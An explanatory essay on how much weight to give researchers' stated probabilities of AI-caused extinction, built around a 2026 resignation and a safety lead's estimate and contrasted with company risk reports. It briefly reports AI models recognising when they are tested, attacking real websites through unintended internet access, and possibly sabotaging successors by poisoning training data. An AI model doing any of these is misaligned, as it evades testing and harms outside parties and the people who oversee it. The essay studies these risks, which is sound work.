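# How much weight a researcher's stated probability of human extinction from AI deserves, and how affiliation bears on it

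## What a stated extinction probability says, and what it means to give it weight

Many people who build, study or fund artificial intelligence have estimated the chance that it ends in human extinction or something comparably bad, and their estimates vary widely. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has given less than 0.01%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, gives 99.9% or more within a hundred years. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

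Most readers cannot check the reasoning behind these numbers, because it depends on technical claims about how AI systems learn and on guesses about systems that nobody has built. Readers who could check it would have little need of the numbers. The rest know only that a person with a certain training, employer and set of interests gave a certain figure. How much should that change their view, and should it matter who pays the person who gave it?

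### Credence and P(doom)

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Extinction by AI has never happened, so a researcher's credence in it can't be based on records of past cases, as an insurer's credence about house fires can. It is a judgement, and some critics think it is too loosely grounded to mean anything.

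P(doom) is the informal name for someone's credence that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The earliest known use is a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI. The comment already questioned the motives of people who gave high estimates. Tyler wondered why they had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and offered attention-seeking ("Doom sells") as one explanation.

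The expression stayed mostly among LessWrong's readers and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the prominent scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning about AI's dangers. That December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained it to a general audience as a score out of 100, giving 5 as an example of a low score. The writer's own score was "maybe 0.05", which is one chance in 2,000 on that scale but one in 20 if read as a probability.

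### Four things a figure has to specify

King (2024) urged people concerned about AI to drop the term "p(doom)" in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, partly because speakers use it for a dozen or so different quantities. Before anyone can compare two figures, each speaker has to specify the outcome, the period, the conditions assumed, and whether the figure already takes other people's views into account.

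The outcome that a probability refers to causes the most trouble. Extinction is the death of every human being. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good. The word "existential" covers both. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) apply it to any outcome from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. They reserve "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly 10% of the world's population but still allows recovery.

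A comment under King's article shows how two people can misunderstand each other's P(doom). Alice gives 90%, meaning the probability of disempowerment. Bob gives 5%, meaning the probability of extinction, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Both think disempowerment very likely, and neither much expects AI to kill everyone. But Alice leaves believing that Bob puts disempowerment at 5%, when he puts it at 95%.

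In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, gave separate probabilities for separate outcomes: about 50% that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% that AI takes over. One newspaper headline gave the 50% as the chance of "doom". Business Insider reported a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over and killing most humans. A reader who saw both reports might think Christiano had changed his mind or was undecided, but the two figures are for different outcomes. Neither is a probability of extinction, since even killing most humans would leave survivors.

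The podcaster Lex Fridman has given 10%, by which, King notes, he apparently means the chance that AI ever kills everyone. Someone who gives 10% for the next decade alone is far more pessimistic. If the same risk recurred every decade, the chance of extinction within a century would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Conditions can hide a disagreement completely. Suppose that AI could cause extinction only by way of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Then, reading the upright bar as "given",

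P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction | superintelligence)

One researcher thinks superintelligence is 25% likely, and extinction 40% likely if it arrives. Her colleague thinks superintelligence is almost certain, and extinction 10% likely if it arrives. Both will put the probability of extinction at 10%, even though they disagree by a factor of four about how likely superintelligence is and about how likely extinction would then be.

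Lists of P(doom) figures sometimes omit the condition an estimate depends on. They give "10–90%" for Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that, if transformative AI arrived very soon, he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover outside that range. He was giving the range of estimates he considered reasonable for that one scenario. Estimates also depend on how people are expected to respond, which speakers often leave unstated. The developer of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai stated this assumption in September 2026, putting the chance of extinction by 2100 at less than 1% and reasoning that people will always find ways to intervene. Someone who assumed no intervention could share all of the developer's technical views and give a much higher number.

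Finally, a stated probability should specify whether it takes other people's opinions into account. An independent impression is what someone believes before adjusting for disagreement from other informed people. In 2024, Hinton put his independent impression above 50%, and his view after taking others into account at 10 to 20%. Someone averaging several experts' figures should ask for independent impressions, because an adjusted figure already reflects other experts' opinions and the average would count them again.

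### Weight and the likelihood ratio

The weight of a researcher's stated probability is how much it should change the hearer's own probability of extinction. If hearing the figure gives someone good reason to move from 2% to 5%, it has a weight of three percentage points. The direction of the change depends on where the hearer starts, so a trusted researcher's 10% should raise the probability of someone at 1% and lower that of someone at 50%.

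The standard tool for calculating such changes is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 20% chance that her brake pads are worn out, and a mechanic on a fixed wage inspects them and tells her they are. He reports worn pads in 90% of the cars that have them and, by mistake, in 10% of the cars that don't, so the ratio is 9. The driver applies Bayes's rule by multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 4 by 9, which gives odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%.

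Now suppose the mechanic earns a commission on every set of pads he sells. He reports worn pads in 95% of the cars that have them and in 60% of the cars that do not. The ratio falls to about 1.6, so the same report raises the driver's credence from 20% to only 28%. But he tells drivers their pads are fine in 40% of cars with sound pads and 5% of cars with worn ones. If he tells her that, her credence should drop from 20% to about 3%, almost the same as if a mechanic on a fixed wage had said it. The commission makes his statements much weaker evidence only when they favor a sale.

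A forecast of extinction can only track present facts that bear on the future, such as the difficulty of alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend). If people in the speaker's position would name much the same figure whether those facts were encouraging or dire, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the hearer should hardly change their own estimate. King observes that many people use a high P(doom) to signal membership of a group, or just to start a conversation. Insofar as they do, a high figure becomes more probable in both cases and is weaker evidence about the facts.

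Someone could in principle measure a mechanic's error rates by having a second mechanic check his cars. Nobody has comparable rates for AI researchers, so the hearer has to estimate the ratio from indirect signs.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson who cannot judge a question directly could still have good reason to trust one apparent expert over a rival. He examined five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five are harder to use when the experts are forecasting extinction.

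Experts' arguments are of limited help to a layperson, who cannot tell whether most of their premises are true. Goldman calls such premises esoteric. A layperson can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. That is some sign that the first knows the subject better, though Goldman warns that practised debaters and coached witnesses can look well informed without being so. Several of the crucial premises about extinction concern machines that do not exist yet, and specialists cannot verify those either.

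On agreement Goldman is at his most exact. Let H be the claim and X(H) the fact that expert X believes it. The likelihood ratio for X's opinion alone is

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the hearer multiplies this by

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H)

If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This holds whether Y follows X 80% of the time or 40%. To add weight, Y must have reached the belief partly independently, for example by running a separate experiment or by seriously trying and failing to refute X's reasons. A small group of reliable, independent experts can therefore outweigh a larger group. Researchers who discuss extinction often share books, teachers and employers, so counting how many agree overstates the weight of their agreement.

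Credentials are one way that experts vouch for each other. A university that awards a doctorate certifies that the holder has mastered the field's methods. A doctorate or prize in machine learning certifies skill in making systems work, which is a different skill from forecasting what those systems will do to humanity.

Affiliation matters most obviously through the interests that come with it. Goldman thinks that if one of two rival experts has a reason to lie, a layperson with nothing else to go on is justified in trusting the other more. Interests can also bias sincere opinions. He cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so it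 does not measure dishonesty. A bias shared by a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to win funding, is harder to spot because colleagues will corroborate one another. Nearly everyone with an informed view of AI has some stake in it, and the direction of the stake is often unclear. A chief executive's warning, for example, might frighten customers away or advertise how powerful the product is.

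Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a question that only specialists can answer today may later become one that anybody can answer. His example is an eclipse forecast for Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people in 2001 could have said whether it was right, but on the day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened, and we would learn little from survival. Someone who gave extinction a 10% chance in the coming decade gave survival a probability of 0.9, and someone who gave extinction 0.1% gave survival 0.999. Ten years without extinction would therefore favour the more optimistic forecast by a ratio of only 1.11.

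Some philosophers doubt that this approach works even in easier cases. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) grants that laypeople have little prospect of settling a technical dispute themselves, which is why Goldman and his successors turned to the reliability of the testifiers, but it recommends giving up the problem. This doubt is most serious for a reader who wants to decide whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right, and less so for one who wants to know whether a stated probability should shift their own estimate by half a percentage point or by ten, since rough evidence can justify a rough adjustment.

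### Two senses of institutional position

A speaker's "institutional position" can mean where the speaker works or what the institution officially says, for example in a published risk assessment or in testimony to a legislature. A headline such as "researcher at company X puts extinction at 10%" names the researcher's employer and can lead readers to assume that the company endorses the estimate.

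Working at an AI company may let an employee see unreleased systems, which would make their stated probability better informed. The job also comes with a salary, often with shares, and with colleagues whose opinions the employee has absorbed, and it may limit what the employee feels free to say in public. An official statement usually has to satisfy executives and lawyers, and the organisation has to stand by it. It also tends to address a narrower question, such as whether one model is safe enough to release. A company can therefore honestly call the risk from its current model low while some of its staff honestly put the probability of extinction within their lifetimes at one in ten. A company's silence about extinction also doesn't show that its staff think the risk is small.

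Leaving a company changes the first kind of position but not the second. A researcher who resigns gives up the salary, may keep the shares, and can usually speak more freely, but no longer sees what the company builds next.

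## A resignation and a figure of more than 10%: Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and did not resign, replied within about a day that Coxon was right and put his own probability of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

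Coxon and Hubinger made different claims, but people soon merged them. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's probability to Coxon and tied it to 2030, a date only Coxon had mentioned.

### What each man said

Coxon's most repeated sentence, as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*, was that those developing the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was marketing, and said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. The thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, contains no percentage for Coxon or his colleagues. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both say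 that AI "could" kill everyone.

Coxon also narrowed the claim himself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to get there first. On this account, the claim about "the people building AI" fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months.

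He gave the Wall Street Journal a forecast of his own. Asianet Newsable quoted him as warning that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", meaning the end of 2027. This forecast is about losing control of AI, which might or might not lead to extinction, and he again attached no number.

Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. In a follow-up post, he called the risk from current models low. He was worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help, and he said this was coming faster than Anthropic had thought.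 The low risk and the figure above 10% therefore concern different systems. The Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that the figure was Hubinger's personal view, not an official estimate by Anthropic.

Hubinger's figure is better specified than most P(doom) figures, since it refers to the death of all humans within ten years. But "more than 10%" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 80%. He also didn't say how he expected governments to respond, or whether he had already adjusted for the opinions of people who disagree with him.

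Hubinger's period ends about six years after Coxon's. If he spread a 10% risk evenly over the decade, he would put the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 at about 4%. He probably wouldn't spread it evenly, because the systems he fears do not exist yet, so his figure for 2030 could be even lower.

### From the statement to the belief

Anyone who wants to learn about AI from these posts has to answer two questions. The first is whether Hubinger really thinks the chance is above 10%. The second is, if he does, how strongly that belief is evidence that the danger is large. A reader can be sure of the answer to one and have very little idea about the other.

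Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believe, so the weight his claim deserves also depends on whether he described them accurately. Others were better placed to correct this part of his thread than any other, and several of them confirmed it. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI backed him in public. Colleagues who disagreed may have kept quiet, so the replies don't show what share of the staff he described correctly, but they are good evidence that some senior people do have this fear.

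A common way to judge sincerity is to look for a costly signal, an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. Suppose the seller of a used car offers to pay for any repairs in the first year. She expects to spend £50 if she knows the car is sound, and £1,500 if she knows the gearbox is failing. If the offer raises the price she can get by £400, she gains from making it only if the car is sound, so the offer is evidence that it is. A buyer would learn nothing from a £300 certificate that any seller could buy for any car. However large the sacrifice, a signal works only if the sacrifice is greater for people who don't hold the belief.

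Coxon gave up equity by leaving Anthropic. In an interview that Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before it would have vested. Employees there have to stay six months before they own any of their promised shares, and he had stayed four. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasted him with earlier researchers who had left AI companies over safety after years of work, when they already owned their stock. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Asianet Newsable said might reach $2 trillion.

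The timing of Coxon's resignation is better evidence of his motives than the resignation itself. People leave jobs for many reasons, but a researcher who was merely bored or unhappy would have had good reason to stay eight more weeks. Leaving early makes it unlikely that he was indifferent to the danger, and it rules out the idea that he was trying to raise the value of Anthropic shares he owned.

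Giving up the equity doesn't rule out other rewards. By 13 September, as paddo noted in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI. Coxon can't have counted on an audience that large, but a researcher who quits a famous company with a public warning can expect some attention, invitations to speak, and respect from people who already share the worry. Someone who valued those things enough might give up the equity without being especially afraid.

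The sacrifice also had limits, since Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, whose value he has not disclosed. At a Stanford event in November 2026, the political scientist Rob Reich asked why he hadn't given them up. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He added that he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. Keeping the shares may not count against him. Most people would keep valuable shares whether or not they feared extinction, so his choice is weak evidence of what he believes. His fondness for money makes the Anthropic equity look like more of a sacrifice, although his OpenAI shares made it easier to afford.

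It is also hard to infer a probability from a resignation. Coxon said he left because the companies were behaving irresponsibly, which people with very different estimates could believe. Someone who put the chance of killing everyone at 2% might well refuse to take part, as might someone who put it at 50%. He told Mills that he was concerned about what the pressure to race would lead to, and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors.

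Hubinger stayed, so he didn't give the evidence of sincerity that a resignation gives. Staying doesn't prove he is insincere, though some people argue that nobody who thought their employer might help to kill everyone would go on working there. A person whose job is to make AI safe, and who thinks the danger is large, has a reason to stay as long as he believes his work reduces it. Coxon seems to see this himself. He said at Stanford that he was not convinced he wouldn't have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back. If a sincere believer could easily stay or leave, the fact that Hubinger kept his job is almost no evidence of whether he is sincere.

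Better evidence of Hubinger's sincerity comes from an essay he wrote ten months before the thread. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted under his LessWrong username, evhub (2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" and said that he remained very worried about future ones. He had adapted the essay from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. He had therefore already expressed the same combination of views to an internal audience, which makes it hard to see his September 2026 statement as a performance for the press. The essay supports his general opinion better than it supports the specific number, which could have been a quick guess.

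*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, described Coxon as the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people start to say publicly what they already thought privately because others have gone first. Each new speaker in a cascade runs less risk than the one before, so speaking becomes a weaker sign of conviction. The later speakers' beliefs can still be independent, though. Hubinger might never have posted his figure if Coxon had not resigned, but he was already worried. Goldman's test for whether a second expert adds anything depends on how that expert came to his belief, and Hubinger did not get his from Coxon.

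### From the belief to the world

Once the hearer has settled whether the researcher is sincere, they still have to decide how far the researcher's belief should change their own view. An example with invented numbers shows how the two inferences combine.

A hearer gives 10% to the claim "the risk is large", which here stands for a set of present facts such as alignment being very hard. A certain researcher would hold an alarming belief with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The 0.3 is there because people can become alarmed for reasons unconnected with the facts, including the friends they have and the books they read. Researchers who hold the belief say so publicly with probability 0.2. Those who don't hold it say so anyway with probability 0.02, perhaps for attention. Then

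P(statement | risk is large) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.128

P(statement | risk is not large) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074

The likelihood ratio is 0.128 / 0.074, or about 1.73. Multiplying the hearer's prior odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 5.2, or a probability of about 16%.

The same statement has a much larger effect on what the hearer thinks about the researcher. The hearer should raise their probability that the researcher holds the alarming belief from 33% to 83%, while their view of the risk moves by six percentage points.

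If only people who held the belief professed it, the ratio would be 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, because the belief is twice as likely when the risk is large. A hearer who started at 10% would then end at about 18%. If believers and non-believers were equally likely to make the statement, the ratio would be 1 and the hearer would stay at 10%. Sincerity therefore affects the hearer's estimate only between these limits, because even a fully sincere statement is no stronger evidence than the belief itself.

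A costly signal is subject to the same ceiling. Suppose that researchers who believe the risk is large resign and issue a warning with probability 0.02, and that those who don't believe it do so with probability 0.0002, because nearly all of them are unwilling to forfeit their shares. Someone who hears of such a resignation can be 98% sure that the researcher believes the risk is large. Their own probability that it is large rises to just under 18%, compared with 16% after an ordinary statement, so the forfeited shares add less than two percentage points.

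Changing how the belief responds to the facts makes much more difference. If the researcher would be alarmed with probability 0.6 when the risk is large but only 0.1 when it isn't, a sincere statement raises the hearer's probability that the risk is large from 10% to 40%. With the original amount of insincerity, it still rises to 27%. A hearer with limited time should therefore spend more of it on how Hubinger reached his view, and whether he would have reached a different one had the research gone better, than on whether he is sincere.

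The hearer still has to convert this result into a probability of extinction. If they think extinction is 30% likely when the risk is large and 1% likely otherwise, the move from 10% to 16% raises their probability of extinction from about 4% to just under 6%. A single sincere and moderately well-informed statement therefore adds roughly two percentage points.

In the example, the hearer should read little into silence. If the researcher says nothing, the hearer's 10% falls only to about 9.5%, because most believers say nothing either. If Coxon is right that senior people tone down their fears for the press, a laboratory's silence is also poor evidence that the people there aren't worried.

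The calculation also assumes that the hearer chose the researcher in advance and then listened, which is not how news reaches people. If 100 such researchers decide separately whether to speak, the chance that at least one of them makes an alarming statement is above 99.9% whether or not the risk is large. Somebody who learns only that "an AI researcher" has issued a warning should therefore barely change their estimate of the risk. This objection applies less to Hubinger's reply than to most, because few people hold a post like his, and someone listing whom to ask would probably have put the head of alignment science at a leading AI company near the top. Coxon was one of many pretraining researchers, and the public heard of him because of what he said.

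### What an insider can know

Employees of AI companies see failed experiments as well as unreleased models, and they know how quickly the work is going. Coxon told Mills that models' ability to recognize when they are being tested, once science fiction, was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Hubinger's remark about recursive self-improvement was also an insider's report on how the speed of research compared with what the company had expected.

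Outsiders can sometimes check reports of this sort. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, independently assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Shapira, in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, summarised its finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with roughly 80% of it coming from AI. This fits what Hubinger had said about pace, so a reader no longer has to rely on his word for that part of the argument. But his testimony and METR's result are not two wholly separate reasons to worry, because both concern the same thing.

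Hubinger is in a much better position than Coxon to judge how alignment work at Anthropic is going. He leads that work, while Coxon worked on making models more capable and spent four months at the company, though he could compare it with OpenAI. There are better grounds for believing Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence than for adopting his 10%. The admission describes the present state of his own field, and colleagues could contradict it if it were false. It's also not something an employer would obviously want said just before a share sale, although some critics suspect that such warnings are a form of marketing.

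Knowledge of unreleased models also goes out of date. On 9 November, two months after leaving, Coxon told students at Stanford that technically minded people had about a year to contribute at the leading companies before recursive self-improvement took over. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, also reported him as saying that the companies give only "lip service" to slowing down, to keep their employees. His account of the companies' motives draws on three years among the people concerned, but he could no longer see the newest results when he made the one-year forecast.

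Insiders pick up opinions at work as well as information. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* discusses David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned a few weeks after Coxon. Robinson was sceptical of predictions of catastrophe when he joined in 2023, but after three years he had decided that he couldn't dismiss them. A sceptic who changes his mind after seeing the evidence is more informative than someone who took the job because he was already alarmed. But the article also observes that it is hard to work anywhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions, so it is hard to tell how much of Robinson's change came from what he learned about the models and how much from his colleagues. Coxon's case raises a similar doubt, since he chose Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety and so may already have had much of his concern when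 he arrived.

The larger limit on inside knowledge is that extinction depends on a good deal that happens outside the company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher arrives at 10% by multiplying four probabilities:

- 0.8 that superintelligence arrives within ten years
- 0.5 that, if it does, it pursues aims its developers did not intend
- 0.5 that people then fail to contain it
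- 0.5 that the result is the death of everyone, as opposed to a disaster with survivors

Working at Anthropic helps a researcher estimate the first number and, to some extent, the second. It gives no special insight into how armies, governments and electricity companies would respond to an out-of-control AI system, or into whether such a system would have the means and motive to kill everyone. Someone could accept everything the researcher says about AI development, put the chance of failing to contain such a system at 0.1 instead of 0.5, and end up with 2%.

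People who disagree about extinction often disagree about these later steps. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, optimists argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop. Paul Christiano disagrees. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he described the advantages he thinks AI systems would have in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, and explained why shutting them down would be harder than it sounds. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Like his 2023 figures, this is not a probability of extinction. Christiano has led safety work at the US government's main AI agency,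 so he has seen more of the official side than most researchers.

No single speciality covers all of this. The philosopher Dan Williams told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, that AI's effects on the economy, political institutions and public opinion interact too much for anyone to study one in isolation. He was talking about AI's impact on society in general, but the point applies at least as strongly to a forecast that everyone will die. Hubinger knows far more than his readers about whether a superintelligence would be aligned, but an expert on military command systems or power grids may know things he doesn't about whether a misaligned one could be stopped.

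## What the company says officially and what its employees say: Anthropic and OpenAI

Less than a month before Hubinger put the chance of human extinction above 10%, his employer, Anthropic, published an assessment of its own models that rated the risk from misalignment "low". The two statements are compatible because they concern different systems. The official rating therefore doesn't rebut Hubinger's estimate, and the difference between them isn't evidence that Anthropic tells the public one thing while its staff believe another.

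### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. When it releases new models, Anthropic also publishes system cards that describe how it tested them.

For most of a year these documents rated misalignment risk "very low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave that rating to the models in use in summer 2025, adding that the risk was "not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic called the risk from a new model, Mythos Preview, very low but higher than for earlier models. The rating was still "very low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July. Three weeks later Anthropic raised it to "low" in its August risk report, and in September it repeated its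 reasons in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Those reasons had more to do with doubt than with new evidence of danger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the older label, but that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic had also asked Claude, its own model, to review the draft with access to internal messages. Claude's review, which Anthropic published, described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The two labels are close enough that Anthropic once printed the wrong one in the summary of another system card, which Anthropic (2026) corrected on 25 June from "low" to "very low" to match the body text.

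Neither label stands for a probability. As thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the company defines risk as expected catastrophic harm. It considers misalignment it knows about, severe hidden misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and severe hidden misalignment that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each of these,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

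Anthropic combines the results into an overall assessment, which it states in a word. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances than about misalignment that would appear everywhere, because tests can miss the first kind. thezvi doubts that the company would detect problems as reliably as it assumes. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and attacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

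### Line by line

| | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Hubinger's September 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Models in use on 15 July 2026, including an unreleased one | A future superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement |
| Period | The present; the next report follows in three to six months | The next ten years |
| Harm | Catastrophic harm, including sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | The death of all humans |
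| Answer | "Low" | More than 10% |
| Approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None stated; he gave it as his own view |

The statements don't contradict each other on any of these points. Hubinger worked on the narrower question as one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report.

The statements are most alike in the kind of harm they cover. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, including existential threats, and the August report covers ways today's models could corrupt their successors, for example by poisoning their training data. If the rating is right, extinction by that route is unlikely. But a successor could also go wrong without being corrupted by today's models. Suppose Hubinger's figure is 12%, and one percentage point of it comes from sabotage by present models. Even if he concluded from the risk report that such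 sabotage was impossible, his figure would still be about 11%.

Official ratings go out of date quickly, so the period they cover matters. In its August report, which described the situation in July, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company's policy gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. One is a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly comes from automation, and METR's October assessment found roughly such a doubling.

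Anthropic's official documents contain a milder version of Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it would need to "accelerate our progress on risk mitigations" to keep risks low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a similar caution from August, when the company said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

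OpenAI's official statements are similarly narrow. According to Axios, it slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. That judgement is about what one model can do and doesn't imply any probability of extinction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in September, International Business Times reported. He was speaking more generally about control of the technology.

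### How much checking an official rating has had

A company's official assessment can also depend on its employees' opinions. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research very low, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this rating rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) also found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the rating on the original report's evidence alone, but later evidence about the model's limits supported the conclusion. Someone who treats the company and its researchers as independent sources may therefore be counting some of the same people's opinions twice.

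Anthropic's later correction of its February report is a stronger reason for caution about relying on official ratings. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its answers. When Anthropic discovered this, it raised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from very low to low. It disclosed the mistake voluntarily, which is a reason to trust its honesty. But Anthropic did not know about the gap when it issued the first rating, and an honest employee speaking for himself would probably have missed it too.

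The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and has redactions serious enough to prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, can also request one. The Next Web noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

### Why companies rarely publish an extinction probability

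Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, wrote that the pilot report took six months of work and drew on information from hundreds of people. To publish a single probability, a company would have to combine its people's estimates using some rule. Suppose three executives who must approve the text put the probability of extinction at 1%, 5% and 40%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 15%, so using the mean instead of the median would roughly triple the company's figure, and at least two of the three would be approving a number they disagreed with. All three might still agree to call the risk from a present model "low".

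A company also has little practical need for the figure, since it can decide whether to release a model without agreeing on what a superintelligence would do in 2035.

Lawyers also have reason to object, because the plaintiff in a negligence case usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm. A document in which the chief executive approved an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction could help a plaintiff even in a case about a much smaller accident.

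Anthropic was preparing a share sale when Hubinger posted, and it declined to comment on his and Coxon's posts. Publishing a frightening probability might put investors off. But American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the material risks, so leaving out a danger that senior staff discuss openly could also lead to lawsuits. Companies usually respond by listing many things that "could" happen, without probabilities. If a prospectus listed AI catastrophe this way, it would be weak evidence of what the company believes, because its lawyers would probably recommend the same wording whether executives put the chance at one in ten or one in ten thousand.

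Anthropic has nevertheless given itself a way to make a stronger official statement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the company can use its risk reports to say that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to continue.

The only figures on extinction are employees' personal ones. An employee who speaks personally avoids the drafting, internal feedback and executive approval that an official statement goes through, but still has the interests that come with the job. Hubinger could post an unchecked number in a minute, whereas a risk report has to set out evidence that others can attack. A personal figure is therefore a better guide to what someone believes than an official rating, which better reflects what the company can defend.

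### Are senior employees more worried?

Samuel Marks leads scalable oversight at Anthropic, the work of finding ways to supervise AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. He joined the discussion of Coxon's resignation in September and said his views were not Anthropic's, Asianet Newsable reported. He thought present methods could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that the industry's tentative plan was to build AI that would align its successors better than people can align today's systems. International Business Times quoted him as saying of his colleagues, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

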